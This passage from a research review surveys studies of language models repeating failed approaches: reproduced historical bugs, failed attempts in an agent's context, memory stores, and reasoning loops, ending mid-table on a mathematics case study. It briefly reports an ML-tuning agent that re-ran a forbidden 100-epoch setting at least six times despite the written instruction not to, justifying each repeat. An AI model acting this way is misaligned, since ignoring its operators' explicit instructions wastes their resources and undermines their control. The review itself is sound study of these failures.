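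With little or no reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move in 0.2% of the well-known positions, 8.2% of those reached by random moves and 51.6% of those with scattered pieces. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%, though nearly half of its illegal moves were answers in faulty notation. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who had fully learned them shouldn't break them far more often on an unfamiliar board. Scattering the pieces probably also puts the player whose turn it is in check more often, which rules out most moves and makes an illegal one more likely.

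Pleiss and colleagues also measured how much worse each move was than the best move, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. When they let GPT-5 reason for longer, its average loss fell by 77% in the well-known positions and by 65% in the scattered ones. They think this suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. But the largest relative improvement, 85%, came in the middle group, whose positions appeared in none of the database games. The scattered positions improved the most in absolute terms, with the average loss falling from about 850 to 299, compared with about 50 to 12 in the well-known positions. Reasoning seems to have helped a good deal on unfamiliar boards, even though play there remained poor.

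The experiment had no human players, and nobody traced the bad moves to familiar positions. It shows that the models depend on familiarity, but a model can play badly on an unfamiliar board without misapplying a remembered strategy.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in computer science. They asked models to design finite automata, simple machines that read a string one letter at a time and accept or reject it. Each machine has a fixed number of states, and its only memory is its current state. The researchers collected 90 textbook-style problems with published solutions and wrote or generated 180 new ones.

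| Model | Published problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 89.5% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% |

Shelat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pair of problems. The published problem is to design a machine that accepts strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is a. In the new one, the fourth-to-last letter must be a, and "bb" must not appear before any a. All three models solved the first and failed the second. The researchers say the two require similar reasoning, and conclude that success on the published problems mainly reflects memorisation.

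The second problem is much harder, though. The smallest machine that solves the first has 8 states, because it must store the last three letters. The second needs 17, because it must store four letters and whether "bb" has appeared. Many of the generated problems are even more complex, so part of the drop in the table must come from difficulty. The prompt also affected performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the new problems rose from 29% to 54% when it was told to try four standard construction methods, and a model that could only recall finished solutions couldn't have improved this way.

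### Training a model to change its method

If misapplied strategies come from training, more training might correct them. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OMEGA* using reinforcement learning on Alibaba's open Qwen models. They generated mathematics problems from templates, trained the models on some and tested them on others that differed in one of three ways.

- **A larger case of the same problem.** A model that trained on counting rectangles in an octagon had to count them in a twelve-sided figure.
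- **A combination of two skills.** After training separately on common factors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials, it had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **A different method.** After training on problems that yield to listing cases, it faced one where listing becomes unmanageable and a cleverer argument is short.

The third kind is closest to Luchins's jars. A training problem asks how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. The solver goes through the possible numbers of c's and adds up the arrangements. The test problem asks how many words of length n can be made from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. Here it is easier to count all 3ⁿ words as if the supply were unlimited, then subtract the three that exceed it, each a single letter repeated n times. The answer is 3ⁿ − 3, which is 240 for n = 5.

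Reinforcement learning clearly improved performance on larger cases of the same problem, especially at easy and medium difficulty. It helped little with combining skills, and little or not at all where the model had to change its method. One would expect this, because training rewarded the familiar method on every problem and never rewarded the model for abandoning it. The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning would fail if the training problems required a change of method.

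Listing cases still gives the right answer for any particular n in the test problem, only more slowly. In the terms used here, a model that keeps listing cases has picked a poor strategy rather than one that can't work.

### New games mistaken for old ones

A model can also treat a new problem as a familiar one when nobody has disguised it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation made to test how AI systems cope with novelty. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games and their reasoning traces. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the benchmark and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

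The models repeatedly interpreted the unfamiliar games as ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and Breakout. One game requires the player to work out combinations of keys, but GPT-5.5 took it for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and scored zero. According to ARC Prize, the models often built a theory of the whole game from a superficial likeness, then spent their moves testing actions that belonged to the other game. Gregory Kamradt of ARC Prize described the same failure in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, saying that a model "holds on hard to its training data".

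ARC Prize doesn't report how often this happened. It used AI coding tools to compare the traces with a written strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings. GPT-5.5's traces came from a separate run with a prompt designed to draw out explicit descriptions of the model's interpretation of the game, which may itself encourage comparisons with known games. Calling a game "like Tetris" may also be harmless. Opus 4.7 more often settled early on one wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 kept switching between several, so the false analogies may have been partly a symptom of not understanding the game.

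People did far better under similar conditions. In the tests described in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, each participant saw a game once, had a single attempt and received the same information as the models. At least two people solved each game in the final set, partly because ARC Prize dropped or revised games that people found too difficult.

The scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from more than one harness, so a newer model's score is directly comparable only if it comes from the standard one. These two models' failures may not be a fixed limit of language models, but we couldn't tell from a higher score alone whether a newer model makes fewer false analogies or abandons them sooner.

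### Methods that used to work

The altered puzzles and riddles all start from a problem that a known method solves, and the original problem serves as the control. A refuted approach never worked on its intended problem, so researchers can't build the same kind of matched pair for it. The link between memorisation and error may not hold for refuted approaches either, because documented failures often appear in training data next to their refutations. A model that has memorised Kempe's proof along with Heawood's objection might be less likely to repeat the mistake.

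## Known bugs as a natural experiment

Software provides the matched pairs that altered puzzles can't. Most projects use version control, which stores every change, so when a developer corrects a faulty line, the history keeps both versions and the surrounding code. The faulty line is a refuted approach because it never did what the developer intended. Researchers can give a model the file up to that line and see which of the two versions it writes.

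### One line, two versions

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Java function that compares two paths, p1 and p2. For each path, the function needs an iterator, an object that steps through the path piece by piece. The code below shows the first iterator, then the two recorded versions of the second.

```java
PathIterator iterator1 = p1.getPathIterator(null);

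PathIterator iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null);   // historical bug
PathIterator iterator2 = p2.getPathIterator(null);   // fix
```

The bug makes the function compare the first path with itself, so it can't detect when the two paths have different shapes. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the buggy line.

The model may have memorised the old file, or it may have made the same slip the original programmer probably made, repeating the line above and forgetting to change one name. Because that slip is so easy to make, this bug alone is weak evidence of copying.

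A model that writes p2 may have memorised the fix or worked out that the second iterator belongs to the second path. A model can also write a line that matches neither version. Someone then has to run the program to find out whether the line is correct or wrong in a new way.

### How often models write the old bug

The first experiments of this kind tested OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on it. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, used 153 security flaws from C and C++ projects. They deleted the faulty lines and everything after them, then accepted Copilot's first suggestion. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, used 16,899 Java bugs that developers had fixed by changing a single statement. Guo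 and colleagues took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java faults, and compared the first line each model wrote with the buggy and fixed versions. The table counts only exact matches, except that it ignores spacing differences for Codex and CodeGen.

| Model | Bugs tested | Wrote the old bug | Wrote the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 153 | 22.9% | 20.3% |
| Codex (largest version) | 16,899 | 26.3% | 13.4% |
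| CodeGen 16B | 16,899 | 25.4% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4 | 546 | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 546 | 11.9% | 13.9% |

Three programmers then reviewed the Copilot suggestions that matched neither version and judged some of them close enough to count, which brought the totals to 51 vulnerable versions and 39 fixes. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that Copilot was more likely to reproduce the flaw than the fix. In some cases, the flaw was a missing safety check, which Copilot could reproduce just by going on to the next line.

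Codex wrote almost two bugs for every fix, which chance can't explain. But the test included only lines where a programmer had already made a mistake. According to research that Jesse and colleagues cite, these simple bugs occur about once in 1,600 lines of code, so the ratio applies to a small and unusually error-prone part of a program.

Guo and colleagues found that bugs and fixes were about equally common. They report that 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but the percentages in their results average about 37%. These range from 15% for Google's small Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, did no better than GPT-4 at avoiding the old bugs, so thinking at length before writing evidently didn't remove the problem.

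### Why a model writes the old bug

The buggy version may be more common in the training data. But developers of code models usually collect a recent copy of each project, which already contains the fix. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) checked six collections of bugs against The Stack v2, a public training set of code gathered up to September 2023, and found about 70% of the fixes in it. Programmers had fixed all the bugs in the Codex experiment by February 2019, at least a year before anyone collected Codex's training data. If that data had contained only current versions of those projects, memorisation should have made Codex more likely to produce the fixes than the bugs.

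Outdated copies get into training data, though, because programmers copy projects and then stop updating the copies. Wu and colleagues found that about 3% of the fixes in the Python collections and around 10% in the Java ones were no longer in the latest version of the project but were still in The Stack v2. Copies from before a fix can remain there in the same way.

The bugs that Codex reproduced had lasted a median of 265 recorded changes to the project, compared with 106 for bugs where it wrote the fix, so they had more time to be copied. But a bug may also last because it looks natural, which would mislead both programmers and models.

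A researcher could separate these explanations by counting copies of the buggy and fixed versions in an open training set, then checking whether models write the bug more often where it outnumbers the fix. This is feasible for StarCoder2, an open model trained on The Stack v2, but not for Codex, whose training data is secret. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, StarCoder2 wrote 27 of the old bugs and 31 of the fixes.

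The surrounding code can also lead a model into the mistake, as the repeated line does in the path example. Jesse and colleagues inserted a machine-written comment describing the code, and Codex then wrote 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes. The program that wrote the comment had seen the corrected line, so the comment may have revealed the fix. But when the comment described the buggy line instead, the ratio still fell, from 2.0 bugs per fix without a comment to 1.6. The training data was the same throughout, so these changes came from the context.

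Code written after a model's training cutoff gives a cleaner test, because the model can't have memorised it. Guo and colleagues came close to this by testing GPT-4o and Gemma-7B on ConDefects, a collection of faults from October 2021 to September 2023, which they describe as less likely to be in the training data. For each model, they counted the lines that matched the old bug exactly and those that didn't match it but were closer to it than to the fix.

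| Model and collection | Exact or near match to the bug | Exact matches as a share of these |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Defects4J | 33.7% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o, ConDefects | 29.9% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-7B, Defects4J | 22.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemma-7B, ConDefects | 30.4% | 19.4% |

GPT-4o produced lines resembling the historical bug almost as often on the newer code in ConDefects as on Defects4J, but on ConDefects it rarely reproduced the bug exactly. Memorisation may therefore explain much of its word-for-word copying on Defects4J, while the code itself may lead it towards similar mistakes. This interpretation is tentative because a line can be spelled much like a bug and still be correct. ConDefects also consists of contest programs, so the two collections differ in more than age.

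To test whether a model makes a mistake because it memorised a particular file, a researcher can rename the variables and reorder the functions without changing what the program does. In the path example, p1 and p2 could become "left" and "right". If memorisation is the only cause, the mistake should become rarer. If the model still makes it, now by using "left" twice, the pattern of the two lines is the more likely cause. Asare, Jesse and Guo and their colleagues all kept the original names, so their results can't separate these two causes.

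Memorisation may explain more of the exact matches than Asare and colleagues think. They doubt it explains many, because GitHub reported that Copilot copies long passages from its training data only about 1% of the time. But that figure describes ordinary use, and a prompt taken word for word from a public file is much more likely to make a model reproduce the text that followed it in training.

Researchers also need to know how often models make mistakes on similar lines where no programmer did. Guo and colleagues had the models complete 546 such lines, mostly from the same files. GPT-4 reproduced 29.9% of them exactly, but only 12.3% of the fixes. They conclude that code with a history of bugs is harder to complete. However, GPT-4 wrote either the bug or the fix exactly in 23.1% of the historical cases, so much of the gap arises because only one of the two versions counts as right. They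 also didn't check whether completions that differed from the clean lines still worked, so the models' bug rate on those lines is unknown. Without it, it is hard to tell whether models are especially likely to make mistakes where programmers did or make them just as often elsewhere.

### Models remember fixes too

If a model has memorised both the buggy and the fixed version, sometimes writing the bug doesn't show that it prefers failed code. Evidence that models remember fixes comes mainly from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. A coding agent receives the project as it was before the fix and a user's description of the problem, and the examiners run tests on its solution. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that people have checked.

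In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) questioned models about these problems before showing them any code. They revealed the description a piece at a time, and experts looked for correct details that the prompt hadn't supplied. Every model gave such details for more than 65% of the problems and recalled part of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18%. A model could guess a file name from the description and general knowledge of the project, so recall of the fix or tests is better evidence of memorisation.

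An agent whose fix perfectly matches the official one may have copied it from the problem description rather than remembered it. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 solutions that had passed the tests, and *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that the problem description already contained the complete solution in 32.67% of these cases.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects. They reworded the descriptions, replaced names throughout the code, reordered the functions and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. The table shows the percentage of problems that agents solved with each model.

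| Model | Original project | Disguised project |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 |

The Gemini model was tested only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its larger drop isn't directly comparable. For the other three, replacing names caused the largest drop of any single change. But names also carry meaning, so an agent that reads "LedgerSuite" instead of "QuerySet" loses a useful hint about what the code does, even if it has never seen the project.

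To check whether the disguise simply made the work harder, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 problems newer than the model. It solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which supports memorisation as the cause of the earlier drop. But if the disguise had reduced its success by the same proportion as before, it would have solved only four or five fewer problems, and chance could have hidden a difference that small.

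The agents spent over 80% of their additional steps exploring the disguised projects. One agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 but submitted the same fix. Much of what the disguise removed was therefore knowledge of where to look, which can help an agent even if it hasn't memorised the solution.

Wu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of having the fix in the training data. They excluded the SWE-bench Verified problems whose fixes were probably in that data and recalculated published scores. The success rate fell by 42.5% of its original value for models from 2023, but by only 5.2% for those from 2025. Newer models seem to depend less on having seen a particular fix. But the remaining problems may differ in difficulty from the excluded ones, since many involve fixes that developers later removed or rewrote.

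Memorised fixes can hide a model's own tendency to make a mistake. Suppose a model has memorised the fixes for 40 of 100 faulty lines and always reproduces them, but makes the historical mistake on half of the other 60. Its measured bug rate is 30%, but it would be 50% on similar code the model has never seen. Memorised bugs raise the measured rate instead. Bug rates on famous projects are therefore a poor guide to a model's bug rate on new ones. GPT-4o's almost equal counts of exact bugs and fixes may mean only that it has memorised both.

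### Would running the tests help?

Unlike a model doing code completion, a coding agent can run its code and correct it before submitting. Tests would catch some reproduced bugs, but these bugs often got into the project because no existing test triggered them. Jesse and colleagues cite research in which the automatic checks that projects run on each change caught none of the simple one-line bugs. An agent that runs only those checks could submit the same bug again. To catch the bug in the path example, it would have to write a new test that checks whether the function distinguishes two different paths.

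The agents that Chen and colleagues studied could run tests, but they were scored on whether they repaired a user-reported bug, which is a different task from writing the original code. To measure how often agents recreate old bugs, a researcher could delete the faulty function from an old version of a project, then have an agent write it again and test its work. The tests that developers later added with the fix would show whether the old bug had returned.

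## Earlier failures in the model's context

When a coding agent's work fails a test, the harness usually adds the failed attempt and the error message to the context, so the model reads both before it tries again. This should make the model less likely to repeat the mistake. Copying from the context is much easier to study than copying from training data, because researchers know exactly what the model read and can delete it.

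### Deleting the attempt and running the model again

A removal test on the context takes five steps.

1. Save the context as it stood just after the failed attempt.
2. Decide what will count as a repeat: the same text, the same method or the same wrong answer.
3. Make a second copy without the attempt. Error messages, summaries and notes that mention it have to go too, and the agent must not be able to fetch it again from a file or web page.
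4. Make a third copy in which harmless text of the same length replaces the attempt, because models often do worse with more to read, whatever it contains.
5. Run the model many times on each copy with the same settings and compare how often the approach appears.

The comparison needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose the approach appears in 45% of runs with the attempt in context and 15% of runs without it, a difference of 30 percentage points. With 100 runs of each kind, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 12 points either way. With only ten of each, it is about 38 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

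### Practice problems in the context

Luchins gave people practice problems before the test. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tried something similar by putting practice problems in the model's context. Mental set is another term for Einstellung. They used six "complex" sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ? and six "shortcut" sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the sevens cancel. GPT-4o and two Llama models solved each kind with and without seeing the other kind first.

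Correct solutions to the shortcut problems took one step when the models answered directly and three when the prompt told them to reason step by step, whether or not the models had seen the complex sums first. If practice had shaped the method, models that had seen those sums should have taken more steps. Haq and colleagues interpret the extra steps under step-by-step prompting as a mental set, but an instruction to write out the reasoning would produce them anyway.

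The experiment is also too small to rule the effect out. Each score is based on six problems, and three of the twelve answers printed in the paper are wrong. For example, the paper gives 15 as the answer to 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, but the correct answer is 16. If the scoring used the printed answers, a perfect solver would have scored four out of six on the shortcut sums and five out of six on the complex ones. GPT-4o got exactly those scores with step-by-step reasoning, so it may have solved all twelve problems correctly.

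### Past mistakes and later mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a clearer effect with a very simple task. The model receives a list of common words, each paired with a number. At each turn it gets one word and adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as right if the model added the correct number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

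When all the earlier answers in the history were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The number of turns stayed the same, so context length can't explain the fall. Larger models were no less susceptible to this effect.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by wrong answers in their context, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning traces didn't refer to those answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

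This experiment shows that errors make further errors more likely, but not that the model repeats a particular error. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the next token continues an error-filled record with more errors. They also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures in each benchmark resembled this effect. That estimate is subjective, and nobody reran those agents without the earlier mistakes.

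In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether models copy an approach. They gave 11 reasoning models a problem either alone or with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

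| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, one wrong draft | Game of 24, no draft | Game of 24, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 77.3% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 78.5% | 43.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 78.3% | 41.6% |

Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, so extra text alone doesn't explain the losses. The two strongest models lost little accuracy, and they lost none on some of the other contests.

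Cheng and colleagues also used the Game of 24 to measure how similar two expressions were, by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 12, and the failed draft is (12 − 4) × 3 + 2 = 26. A model that stays close to the draft might try (12 − 4) × 3 − 2 = 22, which changes one sign. The correct solution 12 × 2 × (4 − 3) = 24 has a different structure. Models produced expressions closer to the failed draft when they had read it than when they hadn't. This comparison is a removal test of the approach itself, and its result suggests copying.

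Reasoning protected the models in the running-total task but not in Cheng and colleagues' study, probably because the earlier text served a different purpose in each. In the running-total task, a model can add the next number without considering whether its earlier additions were right. Cheng and colleagues told the models to study a failed attempt at the same problem they had to solve.

### Does it help to say that the attempt failed?

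When Cheng and colleagues said in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned against copying it, accuracy on most tasks was still well below the level without a draft. The new solutions also remained closer to the draft.

Some models did badly even after recognising that the draft was wrong. In runs where GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft wrong, it solved 28.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 51.9% when it had no draft. Harder problems probably don't explain the drop, since models should, if anything, spot errors more often on easier ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron models recovered much of the loss in such runs and sometimes did better than without a draft.

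Training GPT-OSS-20B to start over after rejecting a draft helped when the draft it was given was wrong. In those cases, its overall accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 problems. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, separated the effect of the failed text from the effect of the label. The experiment used six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, and stopped each agent run just before a tool call that would fail, for example because it misspelled the tool's name. Gumaan then calculated

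D = log p(call | context with a record) − log p(call | context without one).

A positive D means the record made the model more likely to write the failed call. The table shows D averaged over the six models, in natural-log units.

| What the context contained | D |
|---|---|
| No record of the call | 0 |
| A description of the failure, without the call | +4.1 |
| The call and a neutral acknowledgement | +14.5 |
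| The call and a message that it succeeded | +16.6 |
| The call and its error message | +17.4 |

Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. The text of the call accounted for 83% of the effect, and describing the failure without quoting the call removed about three-quarters of it. The effect changed little when the message reported success instead of failure, or when the error message was reduced to a category. An instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help.

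In a second test, on repairing programs, error messages pushed the models slightly away from the faulty code, but having that code in the context pushed them toward it much more strongly. Larger models copied less. A line fitted to the six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion weights, but leaving out one model can move that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on the estimate. The results don't show how today's largest models respond to an error message.

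Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, so the models were unlikely to write them on their own. The result can reverse when the failed action was the model's own first choice. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) reports how often failed moves exactly repeated earlier failed moves when the context contained different information.

| Record of the failed move | Failed moves that were exact repeats |
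|---|---|
| Move and error message | 72% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat | 71% |
| Description without the move | 75% |
| Deleted | 94% |

Deleting the record of the failure restored the context that had produced it, and because the models always chose the most probable token, they usually made the same move again. Keeping the record made repetition less likely here, and most of the remaining repeats can't be attributed to copying from it. An agent that repeats a failure it has just read about may simply prefer the same move as before.

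Deleting failed attempts from the context works better when sampling is random. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small code models did better when they started afresh than when they were given their failed program to repair. Models given the program made local edits to it. The advantage of starting afresh was smaller in the largest model tested, which had 7 billion parameters.

### Agents with a stored memory

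Some agents also store records of past tasks and retrieve the most similar ones for a new task. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared four rules for deciding which records to store. The agents ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini and answered questions about medical records, predicted a car's path or identified network attacks.

| What the agent stored | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
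|---|---|---|---|
| Only its initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. Xiong and colleagues also found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output closely resembled the stored output. That correlation alone doesn't show copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

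A further experiment with the driving agent is better evidence. The researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and for the agent that stored everything, the improvement grew as it handled more tasks. Errors in the stored paths had led to bad outputs, which the agent then stored and reused.

Deleting records that had led to poor results raised accuracy on medical records from 38.9% to 42.7% when a reliable check compared outputs with known answers. When a language model did the checking, deletion lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. An agent working on an open problem would have no known answers to check against.

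Deleting a bad record may not be enough if the agent has already acted on it. An agent that once found a cup in a cupboard might store the rule that cups are in cupboards, then search only cupboards, and later infer the same rule from the record of those searches. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They compared agents that kept their rules with agents that worked out new guidance for each task and then discarded it.

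On ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, an agent using Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 7.2% of tasks when it kept both past runs and rules, and in 30.6% when it discarded the guidance. With Gemma 4, keeping both was slightly better (56.3% against 54.1%). Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules, which fit their explanation but don't prove it. The better-performing design also chose how to use past runs for each task, which may explain part of its advantage.

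Agents can repeat a failure despite a written warning. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that tunes machine-learning models. The agent tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times across several runs, although its instructions said "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test." (Overfitting means learning the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers.) Each time, the agent argued that circumstances had changed. Nobody ran the agent without the warning, so the warning may still have prevented other repeats.

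Trying a failed approach again is sometimes reasonable because circumstances have changed. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) allows for this by counting a proposal as a repeated bad proposal only if it makes the same kind of change to the same part as a rejected trial and the agent gives no new reason to expect a better result. But an agent that always finds a new reason, as the one above did, could repeat its failures and still score well on this measure.

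### Loops without an outside source

A model can also repeat itself within a single reasoning trace. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on AIME problems, generating 20 answers per problem at each of several temperatures. The temperature, T, controls how random the choice of each token is. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, that token is chosen with a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ / T). At a temperature of zero, the highest-scoring token is always chosen.

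The researchers counted an answer as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperature, and smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers at temperature zero, while QwQ-32B, the larger teacher model whose answers it was trained on, hardly looped. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

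Pipis and colleagues explain this with a simple maze in which five paths leave a junction and only one leads to the goal. In the training examples, the walker takes the correct path with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A model that can't learn to recognise the correct path spreads the 0.7 over all five, giving each 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most probable move, so at temperature zero the model goes back, reaches the junction and makes the same choice again.

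In one reasoning trace, a model made a mistake in a proof, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. This comes close to repeating a refuted approach, although no person or document had given the model that approach.

The repeated text may still help keep a loop going once it is in the context. In one case, the researchers cut the trace where a loop began and had both the small model and its teacher continue from there. All five of the small model's continuations looped, and all five of the teacher's escaped the loop. Both models were given the same text, so the small model's own weaknesses must explain the difference. A removal test would also have to delete the earlier repetitions and rerun the small model.

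Newer models also repeat failed drafts. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tested 19 models on rewriting text to meet exact requirements, with feedback after each draft. Among runs that never met a length requirement, 84.8% contained two or more identical drafts. That figure covers only failed runs, and strong models may have few of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had no failed runs on the tasks that combined several requirements.

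### Archives that preserve variety

Some search systems store earlier attempts and show the model a selection. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator to score the results. It keeps scored programs in a database and includes some of them in later prompts. If it always showed the best program so far, the search could easily narrow to small variations on that program.

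AlphaEvolve's database draws on two older methods to prevent this. One, called MAP-Elites, groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group, so an unusual program only has to beat the others in its group to survive. The other divides programs into "islands" that develop mostly separately, so a poor idea can take over one island without spreading to the rest. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, periodically emptied the worse half of its islands and restarted each with a good program from a surviving island.

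Methods such as FunSearch preserve variety among programs that work to some degree. FunSearch discarded programs that didn't run or gave invalid results, so its archive contained no record of them that could steer the model away from proposing them again. Such repeats are tolerable when an automatic test is quick, but not when each test is a month-long laboratory experiment.

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) proposes an archive of failed attempts. A separate curator examines each one and assigns it a failure type from a fixed list. Before a new attempt, the research agent must accept or reject each record and give a reason based on the recorded failure. If the curator classed an incomplete approach as refuted, later agents might avoid a route that would have worked.

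### From the context to the training data

The experiments that changed only the record of earlier attempts show that a failed attempt in the context can make a model more likely to repeat the same approach, even when the attempt is labelled as a failure. The effect is large in small models and often slight in the strongest models tested. These results don't show that models copy failed attempts from their training data equally often.

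A transformer can look up the exact words of anything in its context, whereas a training document only slightly adjusts weights that billions of other passages also shape. In the copyright-trap experiment, the model barely distinguished a 100-token passage it had trained on once from one it had never seen. By contrast, a single failed call in the context was enough to make Gumaan's models strongly favour that call. A failed attempt in the context is also already tied to the current problem, while the model has to make that connection itself for an attempt it remembers from training.

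Labels that mark an attempt as failed may also work differently in the context than in training. In training, a model may have learned a full refutation along with the failed attempt, whereas a label in the context is often a one-line warning. A model that resists errors in its context may still follow habits from training. Reasoning models ignored their earlier wrong totals in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, but other reasoning models often responded to altered puzzles with the answers to the original versions.

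Deleting a failed attempt from a model's context does not change the model's weights, so if the model still produces the same approach, the approach may have come from the training data.

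## Attempts at unsolved mathematical problems

Some mathematical problems have gone unsolved for decades, and models train on much of what people have written about them. A model working on one of these problems therefore has many earlier attempts to imitate, nearly all of them unsuccessful. But researchers can't build matched pairs as they can with bugs and altered puzzles, because an open problem has no known solution to compare against. They have to rely on individual cases, most of which are successful proofs.

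### Eleven runs at one problem

The most detailed record of repeated runs concerns a research-level problem whose author knew the answer. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki wrote it for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. The answer is a single large whole number, and the official solution has seven steps. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* covers eleven runs of one model. In each run, the model started from scratch, could execute code and used roughly 100,000 tokens of reasoning or more. One run got the right answer.

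Naskręcki kept the mathematics secret and described only the role of each step. The table counts the runs that found each one.

| Step | Found in full | Found in part | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a simpler structure inside the problem | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2. Compute a key number | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4. Derive a set of related objects | 2 | 5 | 4 |
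| 5. Express the count in terms of those objects | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Work out which cases meet the conditions | 3 | 4 | 4 |
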